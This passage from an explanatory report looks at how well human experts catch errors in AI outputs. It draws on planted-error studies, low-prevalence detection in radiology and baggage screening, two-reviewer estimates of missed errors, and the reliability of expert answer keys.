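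### Experts who noticed but didn't revise

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) planted errors in an AI's judgements by shifting some of its scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. Twelve experts with teaching experience first scored 12 teaching videos on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw the AI's score and reasons, rated how far they agreed, and could revise their own scores. The researchers told the experts that the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had altered its scores.

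The experts caught 44% of the planted errors, which meant rating their agreement at 1 or 2 out of 5. They also rejected 10% of the AI's correct scores. Larger errors were easier to catch. The experts caught 29% of two-point errors and 55% of four-point errors.

Even 44% may be too high for natural errors. Dong and colleagues altered 34 scores but analyzed only 26. They excluded the rest because the experts' consensus was unclear or because spotting the error required knowledge from outside the video. In practice, reviewers are especially likely to miss errors that require such outside knowledge.

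The experts revised 21% of their own scores when the AI's score was a planted error and 17% when it was correct. An expert who thinks the AI is wrong has no reason to revise, so the low rate doesn't show that they ignored errors they noticed. About one in six of the revisions made in response to planted errors moved towards the wrong score. Because the experts had already recorded their own scores, an error they failed to notice usually had no effect. But a doctor who signs an AI's draft has no earlier version of their own, so an unnoticed error goes into the patient's record.

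### When errors are rare

People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, so experiments in which a third or half of the outputs are wrong probably overstate the share that reviewers catch in practice. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* reports a laboratory experiment in which people searching for a target missed 7% of targets when half of the trials contained one, 16% when one in 10 did, and 30% when one in 100 did.

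Experts show the same pattern. In Evans and colleagues' study, radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers during routine screening, where about 1% of cases had cancer. Six of them later read all 100 mammograms in one session, knowing it was a study, and missed only 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that routine screening had missed. The clinic and the session differed in other ways too, but Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real.

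Adding reviewers may not reduce the number of missed errors. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026), students sorted images of blood cells, 10% of which were cancerous. Individuals missed 51% of the cancerous cells on average, and majority votes of seven students missed even more. A majority vote is more likely to be wrong than a single person's judgment when each person is more likely to be wrong than right.

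Reviewers may miss a larger share of errors as AI improves. *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* found that people became more likely to accept a model's false alarms as the model became more accurate. If a tool's error rate fell from 10% to 1% and reviewers' miss rate rose from 16% to 30%, as it did in the laboratory, missed errors per 1,000 outputs would fall from 16 to 3. A tenfold drop in errors would then reduce missed errors only about fivefold. These numbers are only illustrative, because reading a clinical note may differ from searching an image.

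#### How planting changes the result

Planting errors to test reviewers makes errors more common, which can improve the performance the test is meant to measure. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search for a T that rarely appeared among Ls. Adding 50 trials known to contain a target to 250 ordinary ones helped the students find more targets in the ordinary trials. They improved mainly on targets that resembled the planted ones, so planting wrong doses might do little to help reviewers notice that an allergy was left out. Becker and colleagues think the students improved because targets seemed more common, not because they received feedback.

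Any gain in attention may also be brief. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence.

A hospital may welcome the extra attention, but the measured catch rate would then overstate how many errors reviewers catch when none are being planted. To limit this, Evans and colleagues added cases so slowly that cancers rose only from about 0.3% to 1% of the workload. Planting errors in 1% of the 7,545 notes in the Davis pilot would have given about 75 planted errors in two months, or two or three per physician. That would be enough to estimate a rough catch rate for the whole group on a few kinds of error, but not nearly enough to judge one physician.

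### Do planted errors resemble natural ones?

Airports in many countries have to test their baggage screeners with software that adds stored images of guns, knives and bombs to X-rays of real bags. Screeners who detect too few of these threats may need retraining. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 such images from one European airport. They judged that 34% had a visible flaw or an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun on top of a small purse.

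Screeners at that airport caught 88% of the planted threats. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 95% for baggage screeners. The figures come from different settings, so comparing them doesn't show how planting affects detection, but the gap is a reason not to assume that screeners catch 88% of real weapons.

A planted error can also leave a clue that makes it easier to catch. Lijo had an AI reviewer check AI-written financial briefs with planted wrong figures. When the wrong figure came from another company in the same brief, it appeared twice, and the reviewer caught 89% of these errors, compared with 44% to 67% for other kinds. The reviewer was a model, so these rates don't estimate how many errors people catch. Lijo acknowledges that planted errors can overstate detection and that people miss more when errors are rare, but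 the experiment could test neither. The drafting model made no errors of its own in 140 briefs, so there were none to compare with the planted ones.

Other tests of AI reviewers give some support to the objection. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) found that systems for reviewing scientific papers did worse on real mistakes than on contradictions planted by a language model. Litvak says the most important limitation of the test with 100 planted errors is that it is unknown how closely they resemble natural ones. If researchers plant only subtle errors, a test could instead overstate how many errors reviewers miss.

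The mix of planted errors matters as well as their realism. *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* found 117 errors in 800 consecutive real reports, most often omissions. A test that planted mostly wrong words would be a poor measure of how well radiologists review such reports.

### Estimating the total from two reviewers

Two people who review the same outputs separately can estimate how many natural errors they both missed, without planting any. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations:

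total = first count × second count / shared count

Suppose one reviewer finds 20 errors, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the errors the first one found, so the second's 15 are probably about half of the total. The estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. Together the reviewers found 25 different errors, so they missed an estimated five. The estimate is rough because the counts are small. If 8 errors had been on both lists instead of 10, the estimated total would have been 37 or 38.

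The formula assumes that one reviewer finding an error doesn't make the other any more likely to find it. Suppose the outputs also contain 20 errors of a kind that neither reviewer can see. All three counts stay the same, so the estimate is still 30, although the true total is 50 and the reviewers have missed 25 errors.

In the hospital example, the formula would greatly underestimate the number of missed errors. Two doctors with the same catch rates as before would each find about 129 errors, with about 114 found by both. The formula would give a total of about 147, leaving two or three unseen, but the two doctors would miss 56, as calculated earlier.

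Agreement between experts is therefore no evidence that such errors are absent. One of Dong and colleagues' videos placed the copying of DNA at the wrong stage of cell division. The AI judge flagged the mistake, but all 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. A second reviewer helps more if they have information the first did not, such as the recording of a consultation.

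### A trustworthy answer key

An organisation can also count the naturally occurring errors that reviewers miss by having someone with the full record recheck a random sample of signed outputs. If a sample of 100 notes has no errors, up to about 3% of all signed notes could still contain them. Lijo recommends auditing finished work done with and without AI, then comparing the extra errors with the time saved. If a tool saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three more errors per 100 tasks, it saves time overall only if an escaped error takes less than 18 / 0.03 = 600 minutes to deal with.

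These counts are only as accurate as the answers the auditor treats as correct, so clinicians' own notes make a poor answer key. In *EduPanel*, one researcher set the reference scores after reading the AI's comments, which could have biased the scores towards the AI's assessment. Dong and colleagues tried four other ways of setting the scores, and the experts' ability to tell planted errors from correct scores barely changed.

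Expert answer keys can be wrong even when each question has a definite answer. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems, with answers checked against solutions from the specialists who contributed the problems. The researchers at first marked several of GPT-6 Astra's answers wrong, but the specialists then found subtle errors in their own solutions. In every such case, the model's answer was right. Its final score was 49 out of 50.

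A faulty answer key distorts the result more when the AI makes fewer errors. Suppose an AI gets one of 50 answers wrong and the key is wrong on three others. The AI then appears to have made four errors, but three are errors in the key. A reviewer who rightly accepted those three answers would be recorded as making three false acceptances, while one who rejected them would get credit for catching errors.

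Chandra and colleagues found the mistakes because the model's answers differed from the key. If the model makes the same mistake as the key, the answers match and nobody has a reason to recheck them. An auditor should therefore recheck some of the answers that match the key as well as those that don't.
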